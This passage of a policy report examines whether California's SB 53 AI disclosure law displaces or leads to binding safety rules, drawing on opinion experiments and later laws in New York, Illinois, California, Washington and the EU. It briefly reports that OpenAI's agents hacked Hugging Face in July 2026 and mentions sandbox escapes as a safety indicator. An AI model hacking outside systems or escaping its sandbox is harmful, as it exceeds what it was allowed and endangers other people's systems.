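Support for the tax fell in every comparison where the nudge concerned the same problem. In three of them, the fall was small enough that chance could plausibly explain it: the repeat of the original design, the next version, which stressed the cost, and the last row. Chance was a very unlikely explanation for the combined results on climate policy. The average effect was 0.3 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call small to moderate.

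The nudge about retirement savings did not change support for a carbon tax, which suggests that people were not simply reluctant to pass two policies at once. Deciding on the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge either. The same pattern appeared with an expansion of Social Security, the public pension system. Among online participants, 59% supported the expansion when they considered it first, but only 41% did after considering a retirement-savings nudge.

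The result for policy graduates is probably the most relevant to legislation. All 641 people in that experiment were alumni of a public policy school, and 54% said they influenced policy in a current or past job. They showed the effect despite their expertise. On average, they even rated the carbon tax as slightly less effective than the nudge.

#### When the effect disappeared

In the last experiment, support for the tax was 70% among people who decided on it first and 60% among those who had just decided on the nudge. When the researchers told another group that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions, support for the tax rose to 72%. It rose to 73% when they instead explained that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes. Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge.

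A legislator who presents a disclosure law as a solution may weaken the case for the next law. Legislators may avoid much of that harm, and should lose little support for disclosure, if they say plainly that the disclosure law sets no minimum level of safety.

#### Voluntary action by industry

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. When companies restrained themselves through fairly modest voluntary programmes, all three groups were less inclined to seek stricter government rules.

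Malhotra (2019) described the design in a summary for Stanford's business school. Participants first rated strict proposals, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then learned about a voluntary programme that might require plastic containers to have either 30% or 70% recycled content, and might involve either half or all of the companies. Finally, participants rated the strict proposal again.

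The number of companies mattered more than how much they promised. The researchers also simulated contests between supporters and opponents of regulation:

| What companies do voluntarily | Share of simulated contests that supporters of regulation win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| All companies make a modest change | 16% |
| All companies make a large change | 4% |

In these simulations, the modest change gained companies 52 percentage points, compared with 64 for the large one. A company that cared only about avoiding regulation would have little reason to do more than the minimum, as long as its competitors joined in.

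This result is uncomfortable for supporters of SB 53, because the law requires all large frontier developers to take part but allows their commitments to be shallow. Voters may be reassured to learn that every leading AI company has a safety framework, without learning that one of those frameworks resembles Birch's. However, the participants were reacting to voluntary action, and people may judge a legal duty differently. They might find it more reassuring because the government is involved, or see it as a sign that the problem is serious.

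#### Reasons for doubt

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, noted that scholars had rarely asked whether private action changes what voters want from government. They named the experiments by Malhotra and his co-authors as a notable exception. So the evidence comes from a small number of studies, and most of it concerns the environment.

Dana and Nadler also pointed out that reduced demand for regulation is not always harmful. If companies solve a problem themselves, society may save the cost of negotiating and enforcing a law. But the benefits may be smaller than those of regulation, and they depend on companies making a real change instead of improving their image.

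Real disclosure laws have sometimes helped lead to binding rules. The Toxics Release Inventory did so by alarming the public, and trans fat labels did so by prompting companies to change their recipes. The experiments could not have detected either effect, because participants learned about a mild policy that had not yet produced any information or changed any company's behaviour.

What the public learns from the disclosure probably matters. The Inventory published bad news about billions of pounds of chemicals. A safety framework mostly describes what a company is doing about a problem, so it is more like the green energy nudge. SB 53 makes these reassuring documents public but keeps incident reports, which are more likely to alarm people, confidential except for yearly totals. If complacency is a real danger, this is close to the worst way to divide the information. The state could reduce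 the danger by publishing a short account of each serious incident once the developer has fixed the problem.

### From opinions to legislation

Opinion experiments are weak evidence about what legislatures do. In the first climate experiment, 70% of the people who considered the tax alone supported it, yet the United States has no national carbon tax. Legislators also listen to donors, party leaders and companies in their districts, so a change of 15 percentage points in public support might not affect a committee vote, even if it could decide a referendum.

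Most voters will also never hear of a law like SB 53, so it cannot reassure them. If 10% of voters know about a disclosure law and it lowers support for a safety rule among them by 15 points, overall support falls by only 1.5 points. Legislators, their staff and campaigners are much more likely to know about the law, so complacency among them is the larger concern. The experiments with officials, activists and policy graduates are therefore more informative than those with the general public.

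Participants also made their choices within minutes, usually after reading a short description and without hearing from anyone on the other side. In a real legislature, campaigners for a stricter rule would point out the weaknesses of the existing law, much as the researchers did when they explained how little the nudge would achieve, and that could remove the effect. But companies would spend money arguing that the existing law was enough, and no experiment included that kind of campaign.

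### If nothing stronger could have passed

The strongest reply to the substitution argument is that a disclosure law cannot displace a rule that had no chance of passing. Hamid Ekbia, who directs an institute on autonomous systems at Syracuse University, took roughly this view when Newsom signed SB 53. Munoz (2025), in *California's AI Transparency Law 'Best We Could Hope For' in Current Climate*, reported that Ekbia thought the law put too much of the burden on individual whistleblowers instead of holding companies liable, but given the political climate still considered it "perhaps the best that we could hope for".

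A disclosure law can do little harm by displacing a substantive rule that was unlikely to pass anyway. If such a rule had a 2% chance of passing without SB 53, the law can have reduced that chance by at most two percentage points. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 suggests that a substantive rule had little chance of passing in 2025.

The reply is difficult to apply to SB 53 because legislators in 2025 had more options than the enacted SB 53 and SB 1047. The July version of SB 53 still required independent audits. If that version could have become law, the weaker enacted version displaced the audits, even though a full safety rule was out of reach.

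The chance of a stronger rule can also change after a disclosure law passes. If an event like the July 2026 hack raised that chance from 2% to 30%, a disclosure law that could have reduced it by at most 2 points when it passed could now reduce it by up to 30. But such an event might also end complacency and lead legislators to reopen a subject they had considered closed. Pre-emption does not weaken in the same way. The clause that defeated Massachusetts in 2001 dated from a time when far more Americans smoked and Congress was much friendlier to the tobacco industry.

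#### What would settle the question

The records of the SB 53 negotiations could show whether the bill could have become law with audits. If Newsom's office told Wiener that the governor would sign a bill with audits, dropping them was a real loss. If it threatened a veto, a bill with audits probably never had a chance of becoming law. Public statements are poor evidence because legislators and governors often hide what they would accept while bargaining.

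A broader test would compare disclosure bills that narrowly passed with similar bills that narrowly failed. A bill that wins by one vote and a bill that loses by one vote probably faced much the same public mood and the same industry opposition, so what happens afterwards says something about the effect of the law itself. Suppose that researchers found 200 bills of each kind across many fields and followed them for ten years:

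| Outcome of the disclosure bill | Number of bills | Binding rule within ten years, if disclosure replaces rules | Binding rule within ten years, if disclosure leads to rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly passed | 200 | 16 | 40 |
| Narrowly failed | 200 | 40 | 16 |

With these invented numbers, disclosure would reduce the chance of a binding rule from 20% to 8% in one case and raise it from 8% to 20% in the other. Researchers would have to check whether legislators had revived the failed bills a year later, which would make the comparison less clear. They would also need to include bills from fields other than AI, since too few legislatures have voted on AI disclosure to fill such a table.

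A sudden event can provide a rougher test for AI. Legislators everywhere learned about the Hugging Face hack within days of one another, when only some places had a disclosure law. If the substitution argument is right, places with a disclosure law should have been slower to propose binding rules afterwards than places without one where legislators had been equally worried about AI before the hack.

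## Have AI laws become more binding since SB 53?

AI laws in the United States have become slightly more binding since Newsom signed SB 53. New York adopted most of SB 53's text in place of a stricter bill. Illinois added compulsory audits starting in 2028, and California has passed rules for AI auditors that don't require any developer to hire one. None of the three states bans the release of a dangerous model. There is little sign that sponsors of these laws relied on developers' disclosures under SB 53. They mostly borrowed its wording, or pointed to accidents and public warnings.

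### New York's RAISE Act

New York came closest to a substantive rule. Its Senate passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025 by a near-unanimous vote, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The vote came more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a crime without meaningful human intervention. Developers also had to put "appropriate safeguards" in place before release. Both duties were substantive standards, much like the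 one in SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amending bill, which she signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the entire original text and replaced it (New York State Senate, 2026).

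| Matter | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned |
| Safety plan | Must describe reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | Must describe in detail how the developer handles ten topics |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries of risk assessments and their results |
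| Unredacted safety plan | Open to the Attorney General on request | Kept by the developer for five years |
| Reportable incidents | Includes failures of important controls that show a higher risk | SB 53's four kinds |
| Deadline for reporting | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

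Most of the RAISE Act's new text comes from SB 53. The act uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same ten topics for a framework, often word for word. Its findings also repeat the California Report's case for gathering evidence through disclosure. The legislature had already dropped a requirement for outside audits from an earlier version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

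New York improved on SB 53 in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. They must also describe their approach "in detail", which would make Birch's two-page framework harder to defend, although Birch could still describe in detail how its senior staff use their judgement. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law. The office can make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and large developers will pay towards its costs (BillTrack50, 2026).

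Starting in 2028, the office must also report to the legislature every year and may recommend changes to any part of the law, including what developers have to do. SB 53 doesn't give any agency that job.

The rewrite also postponed the law. The original text would have taken effect in March 2026, before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face that July. Under that text, a "critical failure" of technical controls counted as an incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, so OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that it had nothing to report. The company might still have argued that the hack showed no such risk, or that an unreleased model was not operating in New York. The amended law uses SB 53's definition of an incident, so a similar hack in 2027 could raise the same doubts in New York as the 2026 hack did in California.

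#### Did SB 53 displace the release ban?

New York offers the best evidence so far for the substitution argument in AI. Both chambers of its legislature had approved a limit on what developers could release. Governor Hochul could then turn to SB 53, a weaker text that California had already adopted. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes to the bill followed pressure from the technology industry, and that its sponsors wanted stronger safeguards.

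New York could not have learned from SB 53's results, because the amending bill appeared on 8 January 2026, a week after SB 53 took effect. Legislators could have addressed Hochul's complaint about vagueness without dropping the ban by telling the new office to define "unreasonable risk", though the office would have faced the same shortage of reliable tests as everyone else.

But Hochul might have vetoed the RAISE Act if SB 53 had not existed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 when there was no disclosure law for him to prefer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* also points out that Hochul signed soon after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. Records of her negotiations might show whether SB 53 made the difference. Either way, the New York vote weakens the claim that nothing stronger than SB 53 could pass a legislature in 2025.

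### Illinois adds audits

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The law made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Parts of it take effect in January 2027. The framework and audit requirements begin a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

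Most of the act mirrors SB 53. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later California bill, describes the act's audits. Every year, each large developer must hire an outside auditor and give it all the material it reasonably needs. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The report must also describe the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The state Attorney General and emergency agency can read the full report, and the public gets a summary.

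The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required similar audits starting in 2030, but California's legislature removed that clause. Davis Wright Tremaine described the three states' laws as a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country. California's developers will therefore probably face audits under Illinois law two years earlier than the removed clause would have required.

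Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) called this a move from transparency to verification. The auditor checks whether a company did what the law and its own framework require, not whether its models are safe enough. Alder's auditor would report that the company had tested its safeguards for ten days instead of the promised thirty. Birch's auditor might report that senior staff had approved the model, as the framework said they would.

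#### Audits and penalties

An audit makes a broken promise easier to discover, but that may not be enough to prevent it. Suppose Alder would gain $5 million by cutting its test short and launching twenty days early. The authorities have a 10% chance of finding out without an audit and a 90% chance with one. The table compares the expected penalties under SB 53's maximum and under New York's original maximum for a first violation.

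| Maximum penalty | Expected penalty without an audit | Expected penalty with an audit |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.1 million | $0.9 million |
| $10 million | $1 million | $9 million |

Alder would lose money by breaking its promise only if it faced both the audit and the larger penalty. Bad publicity could change this calculation, since Alder might lose customers or staff over a published audit summary. But an audit also gives Alder a stronger reason to remove the thirty-day promise from its framework.

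#### What Illinois learned from California

Illinois legislators passed the bill in late May 2026, about seven months before Cal OES's first summary of incidents was due. They could read developers' published frameworks but had no official record of what had gone wrong. The July hack cannot explain their decision, because it happened after they passed the bill.

SB 53 may also have made the Illinois bill easier to pass, because developers were already following a law with almost the same wording and Illinois only had to persuade them to accept the addition of audits. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records broad support from both parties. Trans fat labels similarly made a later ban easier. This favours the stepping-stone argument, although Illinois took a small step and was not clearly responding to disclosed evidence.

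### California's rules for auditors

Newsom signed two more AI safety bills on 9 September 2026, soon after the July hack. California was the only one of the three states whose disclosure law was already in force, so its quick reaction is evidence against the idea that such laws make legislators complacent. But neither bill gives developers a new safety duty.

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 creates a system for approving "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The signed text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). By January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors can apply, what qualifications they need and when they can lose their status. Approved auditors must report on their methods and funding every year. The companies they assess may pay them, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

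Using these organisations is voluntary, and SB 813 expressly states that developers can build or release a system without hiring one or undergoing an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, though, a court can consider an audit as relevant evidence. This gives careful developers some reason to commission an audit, but it also gives developers that expect a bad result a reason to avoid one.

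Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 regulates AI auditors but does not require developers to hire them. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by January 2029. After that, nobody may sell or carry out the audits it covers without registering. Auditors must also follow independence rules, such as not negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it.

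#### How SB 813 became weaker

The June 2026 version of SB 813 was stronger than the final law. It would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards for AI systems, one for legal compliance and one for safety well beyond the legal minimum, but neither would have required developers to undergo audits. The final law has no commission and directs the agency to consult working groups and consider existing standards. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* incorrectly reported that the law includes the commission.

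Before this, legislators had removed audit requirements from several California bills, including SB 53 and bills on healthcare AI and companion chatbots. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could conduct an audit and how. It quoted a joint letter in which trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, called the market for AI audits "virtually non-existent".

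This makes SB 813 and AB 1405 look like a sensible first step, since a state cannot easily require audits before it has auditors. But TechNet then opposed SB 813, which was meant to supply the missing standards, arguing that a California standard would conflict with those of other states. The Chamber objected, fairly, that the commission's seven members could not know enough about every use of AI. Legislators could wait a long time for the industry to agree that auditing is ready.

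#### The evidence behind the two laws

The committee's analysis of SB 813 cited growing support for independent evaluation among companies, other states and federal policymakers as a reason to act. It discussed SB 53 as existing law and mentioned that the bill's audit provisions had been removed, but it did not refer to any framework, risk report or incident report that a developer had produced under the law.

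The explanations changed after the summer. Gizmodo reported that Newsom mentioned "recent incidents". In his press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, McNerney referred to warnings from that week about powerful AI agents and noted that Newsom's expert group had recommended independent evaluation. The Senate first passed SB 813 by 31 votes to 7 and approved the final version by 37 to 0. Legislators may have been more worried by then, or may have had less to object to once the commission was gone.

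Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards compulsory audits and that more rules would probably follow. The Government Operations Agency made this more likely in November, when it recommended measures including access for independent evaluators.

If the legislature adopts these recommendations, it will be partly because of SB 53. The hack revealed a gap in the law's definition of an incident, and Cal OES helped write the proposal to close it. Officials would have learned from running the law, though little from developers' filings. But the recommendations are not law, and the legislature has removed mandatory AI audits from bills before.

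### Congress and the White House

Most federal proposals have tried to limit state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The ban would have blocked the RAISE Act without putting a federal safety rule in its place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban from the bill.

Trump tried again with an executive order in December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so New York and Illinois could still legislate. But the threat may have made a law that matched California's more attractive to New York, because Hochul could say she was not adding to a patchwork of conflicting rules.

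#### A floor or a ceiling

A federal disclosure law could either allow states to set stricter rules or prohibit them from doing so. If Congress copied SB 53 exactly but prohibited stricter state rules, Illinois would have to give up its audits, which it could otherwise keep, and developers would have fewer duties than before Congress acted. The cigarette labelling act of 1965 set this kind of limit on health warnings.

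When Newsom signed SB 53, he wrote that California would need to bring its law into line if Congress adopted standards that "maintain or exceed" the state's protections (Axios, *Newsom signs major California AI bill*, 2025). The same day, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill under which companies would evaluate advanced AI systems and collect data on the likelihood of accidents (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

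The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would combine stronger federal duties with a three-year ceiling on state rules about developing AI models. Every six months, an outside auditor would check whether a large developer had complied and whether its framework and safeguards were adequate. Birch could pass an Illinois audit by following its weak framework, but it would have trouble passing this one. A federal centre would license the auditors, review their results and refer problems to the US Attorney General.

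Developers would face more scrutiny than under any current state law if the federal audits worked well. But if the centre lacked staff or political support, the states could not make up for it during those three years. The draft supports part of each argument, because it builds on SB 53's disclosure duties and stops states from going further.

#### An order and an accord

The federal government has already restricted particular models without a disclosure law. On 12 June 2026 the Department of Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). This order was far more binding than anything in SB 53, but it applied to one company, so other developers could not use it to predict which models the government would restrict.

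The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers more companies than SB 53, but it is voluntary, so a company that ignores it does not break the law. Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

SB 53 might give some of these promises legal force. California could penalise a large developer that wrote them into its frontier AI framework and then broke them, or one that falsely claimed to have had an outside safety audit. A developer can avoid the first penalty by leaving the accord out of its framework.

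The accord could also make stricter laws less likely. In experiments by Malhotra and his co-authors, modest voluntary action by a whole industry greatly reduced support for regulation. The accord is close to the situation they tested, since six prominent companies made the same promise beside the president. It came after a summer of serious incidents, when Congress might have been more willing than usual to pass a binding rule.

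### The European Union's duty to reduce risk

The EU set a substantive standard for the most capable general-purpose models without first using a disclosure law to gather evidence. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines that standard with documentation requirements. The duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

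All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test their models, protect them against theft, report serious incidents and "assess and mitigate" the systemic risks. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.

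Cooley grouped parts of the AI Act with California's and New York's disclosure laws, which is reasonable for the documentation duties, but the Act's duty to mitigate is stricter than a disclosure rule. SB 53 requires Birch to state whether and how it reduces catastrophic risk, while the AI Act requires it to actually reduce systemic risk. If the Commission decides that Birch has not done enough, it can require better safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model.

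The penalties are also much larger. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

The EU dealt with the shortage of precise tests by adding a code of practice in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter must decide how much risk is acceptable and hold back any model that exceeds that limit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Companies can set a high limit, so this is still a standard rather than a precise rule. But the Commission can challenge that limit, whereas California's Attorney General has no clear power to reject a framework for being too lenient.

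The EU case shows that a legislature can require both disclosure and risk reduction before settling on a test with a passing score, but not that the combination works. "Systemic risk" and "mitigate" are vague terms, and developers will learn how strict the requirements are only as the Commission applies them. American opponents of the RAISE Act's release ban could argue that Hochul was trying to avoid this uncertainty.

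### What companies and opponents want now

#### OpenAI

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. After Newsom signed it, SiliconANGLE reported, a company spokesperson said that the law, if California implemented it correctly, would be "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". In 2026 the company supported Illinois's mandatory audits, asked California to widen SB 53's definition of an incident, and backed SB 813 and AB 1405. Its head of public affairs, Chris Lehane, said in September that a new chapter in AI capabilities required a new chapter in policy. According to Gizmodo, he also said that OpenAI would work towards international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

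The company may have become more worried about its own models, or it may have expected stricter laws and wanted to influence them. Its support for SB 813 and AB 1405 does little to distinguish between these explanations, because neither law requires it to do anything. Its support for SB 315 is better evidence of a real change, since the audits will cost it money and could expose its mistakes. But one yearly audit under a familiar law may be much cheaper than fifty different state rules or a ban on releasing certain models.

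#### Anthropic

Anthropic has moved furthest towards binding rules. In 2024 it argued that governments should develop third-party testing gradually, by trying a system and learning from the results. In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was time to "go beyond transparency" because the risks had clearly arrived.

Amodei compared AI regulation to aircraft certification. His plan, like the draft bill Anthropic later sent to Congress, would have outside evaluators test the most powerful models and let the government stop a dangerous release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under the framework Anthropic published with the essay, evaluators would see unredacted risk reports and publish their view of whether the developer had judged the risk correctly. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding,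 so that evaluators would not depend on the companies they assess.

Anthropic supported disclosure because it expected evidence to lead to better rules, and within a year it was calling for those rules. This appears to fit the stepping-stone argument, but the evidence Amodei emphasised was the hacking ability of one of Anthropic's own models, Claude Mythos Preview. He did not cite a pattern in other developers' frameworks or in the reports to Cal OES. SB 53 allows a developer to include its transparency report in a longer document about a model, so some of what Anthropic published about its models may also have met the law's requirements. However, Anthropic had been publishing such documents for years before California required them.

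Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that the proposal went far beyond anything being seriously considered in Washington. It also predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its position or frightening predictions as marketing. The first accusation has some basis, since a large company can pay for testing more easily than a new competitor can. But the proposal would also let the government block Anthropic's own most profitable releases.

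#### Opponents of state regulation

TechNet's main objection is that developers could face conflicting rules. In its letter on SB 813, it cited a proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut that took different approaches to independent verification. One state might require an audit method that another did not accept, so a developer could pay for two audits without becoming any safer.

This objection has less force against disclosure laws now that New York and Illinois have largely copied California's. It could gain force as states go beyond California's text. Only Illinois requires audits so far, and California may soon require a different kind. But if companies oppose every difference between states, the weakest law that several states share can limit what any of them requires. New York dropped its release ban partly because it aligned its law with California's.

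Trump has also continued to oppose strict rules while accepting some oversight. At the time of the White House accord, he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. His administration supports voluntary outside audits and has restricted access to particular models, but it has not supported giving states power to decide which models are safe enough to release.

### Comparing the steps

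| Step | More or less binding than SB 53? | Evidence behind it | Which argument it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | More: developers must reduce systemic risk | None from SB 53, which came later | Neither, but it shows that a standard need not wait for disclosure |
| Federal moratorium, 2025 (failed) | Less: it would have blocked state laws | None from SB 53, which came later | Neither |
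| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | More: a ban on releases that pose unreasonable risk | None from SB 53, which came later | Neither, but it shows that a stronger bill could pass a legislature |
| Executive order on state AI laws, December 2025 | Less: it threatened state laws without replacing them | None from SB 53, which was not yet in force | Neither |
| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | About the same, with faster reporting and an office that can make rules | SB 53's text, but not its results | Substitution |
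| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | More for developers, but states could not regulate model development for three years | SB 53's disclosure model | Both, in part |
| Commerce Department order, June 2026 | More, but for one company | No known link to SB 53 filings | Neither |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | More: yearly audits from 2028 | SB 53's text and industry support | Stepping stone, weakly |
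| California SB 813 and AB 1405, September 2026 | No new duty for developers, but binding rules for auditors | Incidents, public warnings and expert advice | Stepping stone, if compulsory audits follow |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Less: voluntary promises | It followed the summer's incidents | Substitution, if it delays a law |
| California agency's recommendations, November 2026 | Much more, if the legislature adopts them | Gaps in SB 53 that the July hack exposed | Stepping stone, if they become law |

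## Which features make a disclosure law more likely to lead to binding rules?

A disclosure law is more likely to lead to binding rules if officials can use the evidence it produces and somebody has a duty to act on that evidence. SB 53 is weak on both points. In its November 2025 critique, ARI welcomed the law as a first step but gave four reasons why Congress should not copy it:

- nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their promises;
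- the promises do not have to meet any minimum;
- no agency can update the law's requirements as the technology changes;
- nobody has emergency powers, and a company that finds a catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty under the law to reduce it.

ARI thought the difficulty of updating a law would matter more in Congress than in California's legislature, which passes hundreds of substantial bills a year. Congress can take years to amend a law even when most members agree it needs changing.

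### Would an early minimum lock in poor practice?

Opponents of early minimums reply that a rule written too soon can make poor practice permanent. Anthropic, in endorsing SB 53, praised it for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" it saw in SB 1047. If a legislature had required every developer in 2025 to run a particular biology quiz before releasing a model, every model might get full marks by 2027. The quiz would then reveal nothing, but developers would still have to run it and could cite it as proof of care.

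*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules with high-level principles such as "AI systems should be safe and secure". Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends that governments start mainly with principles, closely oversee how developers follow them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. The requirements should then probably become more specific.

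This advice depends on seven assumptions. Schuett and colleagues assumed that the risks are changing quickly and hard to understand, that many safety practices are new, that developers are best placed to improve those practices, and that developers have incentives that conflict with the public interest. They also assumed that regulators lack expertise and information, that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with some uncertainty. If these assumptions are wrong, more detailed rules might be better from the start.

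The assumptions fit some risks better than others. Disconnecting a computer from the internet is an old precaution that officials can easily understand, so a precise rule about test sandboxes makes sense sooner than a pass mark for a biological test. Schuett and colleagues also accepted that governments could already write some requirements as rules.

Their argument is a good reason not to write detailed technical rules now, but it does not justify SB 53's lack of any minimum standard. ARI's example of a better law was the original RAISE Act, which required companies to avoid unreasonable risk. A duty like that does not prescribe a particular test, and companies would have to do more as better safeguards appeared. Under the approach Schuett and colleagues recommended, Birch would also have to defend its release decision to a regulator. SB 53 does not include a duty to avoid unreasonable risk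 or require companies to defend their release decisions to a regulator.

Anthropic also agreed with ARI about updating the rules. In its endorsement, it asked that regulators have the power to update them and that developers give more detail about their tests.

### Evidence that officials can use

#### A common reporting format

Officials cannot compare developers if each one chooses its own measures. Social media companies' reports on government requests and removed posts had this problem. By 2021, 88 technology companies had published such reports (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024, *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*). But each company decided what to count and how, and few gave outsiders enough access to check the figures.

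The European Union then required the largest platforms to report on a common set of subjects. In the first round, X disclosed figures it would have had little reason to volunteer. It had over 2,000 content moderators whose main language was English, but no more than two for each of several others, including Dutch, Polish and Hebrew.

Bommasani and colleagues proposed a similar format for AI developers. Every developer would publish the same indicators in one place and under the same headings, explain the context, and show how it calculated each figure. Someone other than the developers would choose the indicators. A safety version might include the rate of sandbox escapes, with every developer using the same definition of "escape".

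Companies would have to build systems to collect these figures, and some of the money might otherwise have gone into safety. A fixed list can also distort behaviour, as the surgery report cards did.

#### Independent verification

Outside audits make it harder for a company to publish false or selective figures. Illinois will require them from 2028, but auditors are useful only if they are free to criticise the company.

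American air safety has a well-tested model of an independent investigator. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident, and a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, regulates aircraft. The board was part of the Department of Transportation until 1975. After cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners, critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations, and Congress made the board independent.

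McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) reported in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* that the board had made well over 10,000 safety recommendations and that the responsible authorities had adopted more than 80% of them. The board also studies near misses, most of which SB 53 leaves out. Because the board cannot make rules, its record suggests that a trusted investigator can produce binding changes by persuasion alone. But investigators cost money, and in AI they would need access to secrets that thieves or rival companies would want.

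### Somebody with a duty to act

#### An agency that can make rules

If only the legislature can turn evidence into a rule, supporters have to win a new vote for every change. An agency with rule-making power can act under the original law, as the FDA did when it removed artificial trans fat from food. The agency also needs expert staff, or it will depend on companies to explain their own reports.

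Supervision gives unelected officials a lot of discretion. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* warns that supervisors can hold real power with limited accountability. It therefore recommends supervision only where no other approach could achieve the goal, the goal is important enough to justify the risk, and supervision could work.

#### A fixed review date

Governments often promise to review their rules and then do not. McCray and colleagues looked for American programmes that practised "planned adaptation", which means committing an agency to reconsider a rule and making a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the review. Only five of the 32 initiatives they examined qualified. Another six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them.

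Scheduled review has worked well for the limits on particulate matter, the tiny particles in smoke and exhaust fumes. In 1977 Congress told the EPA to review its main air quality standards every five years. Congress later gave the agency more money for particle research than the agency had requested, and the EPA planned a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews. The first standard covered all airborne particles. When studies linked the smaller ones more strongly to illness, the EPA changed the standard to cover particles under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5.

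The EPA often missed its five-year deadline and began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to. A review date therefore works better if someone outside the agency can enforce it.

Highway safety was less successful. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration actively studied the effects of its past rules and published a series of reports. But the agency staff McCray and colleagues interviewed did not know of any case in which it had used the studies to adjust a rule, a pattern the researchers called "learning without changing". SB 53's yearly summaries could easily end the same way, because nobody has to respond to them.

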